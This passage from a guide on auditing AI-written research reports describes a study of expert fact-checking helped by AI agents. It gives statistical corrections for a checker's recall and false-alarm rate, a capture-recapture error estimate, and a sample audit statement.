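Scoring the checker against an expert's verdicts assumes that the expert is right. *DeepFact* tested this assumption with PhD-level specialists in fields such as control theory and public health. The specialists wrote questions about their own research areas, deep research systems answered them, and the specialists checked about 40 claims in each report. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests for which the researchers already knew the correct verdict. Some were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed, but most were real sentences that they had changed to include an error. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on a hidden test, yet they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

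Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained a planted error, so a specialist who called every claim unsupported would have been right 84% of the time. The specialists' result is therefore even worse than it first appears, and they must have accepted many false claims.

The researchers then had the specialists revise their verdicts in three rounds. In each round, an AI agent checked the claims and submitted its evidence wherever it disagreed with the current verdict. The specialist compared the two arguments and changed the verdict only if the agent's was stronger. Each later round started from the revised verdicts and used a stronger agent. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

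The published percentages show that, on the 143 hidden claims in the first round, the specialists corrected 32 wrong verdicts after seeing a correct agent's evidence and kept 19 correct verdicts when the agent was wrong. The agent misled them on only 4 claims. But the specialists corrected none of the 16 verdicts that they and the agent had both got wrong, because reviewing disagreements can't reveal an error that both sides accept.

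The study reports no comparison with specialists who rechecked their claims unaided, so a second look may explain part of the improvement. The number of claims needing expert work fell from 621 at the start to 361, 247 and 182 in the three revision rounds, which together took only about a third of the experts' time. In a simulation, reviewing three quarters of the disagreements still gave a final accuracy of 89.5%.

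Published answer keys also contain mistakes. The *DeepFact* checker's verdicts differed from 29 labels in SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims. In 12 of these cases, SciFact's own evidence didn't support its label. One claim labeled as supported was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, but the cited study's finding of no association covered only common variants of the gene.

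An auditor can use the same procedure on a smaller scale. The expert first records a verdict on each claim, then sees the checker's evidence wherever their verdicts differ. The expert's batch should include some claims already known to be supported or unsupported.

### Correcting the counts

With estimates of recall and the false-alarm rate, the auditor can correct the audit's results. The three calculations below use separate invented cases.

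Suppose first that the auditor checks 60 random claims from the insulation report and finds no errors. For a perfect checker, the earlier 3/n rule limits the error rate to about 5%. If the checker's recall is r, however, it exposes a wrong claim only with probability r. When a share p of the claims is wrong, the chance of finding nothing in n claims is (1 − r × p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3 / (n × r) = 3 / (60 × 0.5) = 10%

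At 50% recall, the 400-claim report could still contain up to about 40 wrong claims (10%) even though the audit found none in the sample. The recall figure is also uncertain. If it comes from a checker that found 10 of 20 planted errors, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. At 27% recall, the upper limit rises to about 18%, or roughly 72 wrong claims.

In the second case, a checker flags 48 of the report's 240 cited claims, or 20%, and nobody has yet sorted the flags. The checker has a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The flagged share q consists of wrong claims that the checker caught and sound claims that it flagged by mistake:

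q = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Here f is the false-alarm rate. Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f) = (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) ≈ 17%

The corrected estimate is about 40 wrong claims. The checker would have caught 28 of them and missed 12, and its other 20 flags would be false alarms. The correction estimates how many claims are wrong but not which ones, so someone still has to read the flags.

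The estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were actually 15%, the same 48 flags would imply an error rate of only 9%. At 20%, false alarms alone could account for every flag. An auditor who uses this formula should therefore test the checker on many sound claims as well as on planted errors.

The third calculation needs no planted errors. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Two checkers read the same claims separately, and a person confirms their findings. One finds 12 real errors, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second checker therefore found half of the first checker's 12 errors. If it found half of all the errors, its 10 imply a total of 20:

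12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, which leaves an estimated 4 unfound. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. If the lists had 5 errors in common instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24, not 20.

The calculation assumes that the second checker is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first one did. AI models often break this assumption because they miss many of the same things. Suppose the report contains 10 more errors that neither checker can recognise. The true total is then 30, but the two lists don't change, so the formula still gives 20. Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if the checkers specialise, for example one in citations and the other in arithmetic, because their lists overlap less. Two general checkers from different developers are a better choice, but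 their estimate is still best treated as a rough minimum.

### What the audit statement should contain

The audit should end with a short statement that lets a reader judge how much it could have missed. For the invented report, it could contain:

| Item | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claims covered | 180 of 400: all 30 behind the headline and a random sample of 150 others, drawn separately for each type |
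| Checks used | Source checks for 68 claims, tracing for 52 numbers, log checks for 20 descriptions of the work, a review of 40 inferences, and a re-derivation of the headline |
| What each checker saw | The source checker saw the claims and the full cited pages. The session that re-derived the headline saw the question and the meter data but not the report |
| Errors found | In the sample, 18 unsupported claims: 7 of 60 cited claims, none of 40 numbers, 9 of 34 inferences and 2 of 16 descriptions of the work |
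| Error rates of the source checker | It found 9 of 10 clear planted errors and 6 of 10 subtle ones, and flagged 3 of 40 sound claims. A person read every flag |
| Unresolved items | Two sources that the auditor couldn't open, and the choice of comparison group, which moves the estimated saving between 1 and 8 percentage points |
| Cost | 45 hours of work and €300 in model fees |

The statement should also name the model versions and attach the prompts, because the measured recall applies only to them. If nobody has tested a checker, the entry for its error rates should read "not measured". In this example, only the source checker has measured error rates, so the clean result for the 40 numbers is weaker evidence than it looks.

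A reader can use these entries to correct the audit's count. The source checker found 15 of 20 planted errors, a recall of 75%. The audit found 7 unsupported claims among the 60 sampled citations, and dividing by 0.75 suggests that the sample contains about 9. At the same rate, the 232 cited claims from which the sample was drawn would contain about 36. These estimates exclude the two unopened sources.
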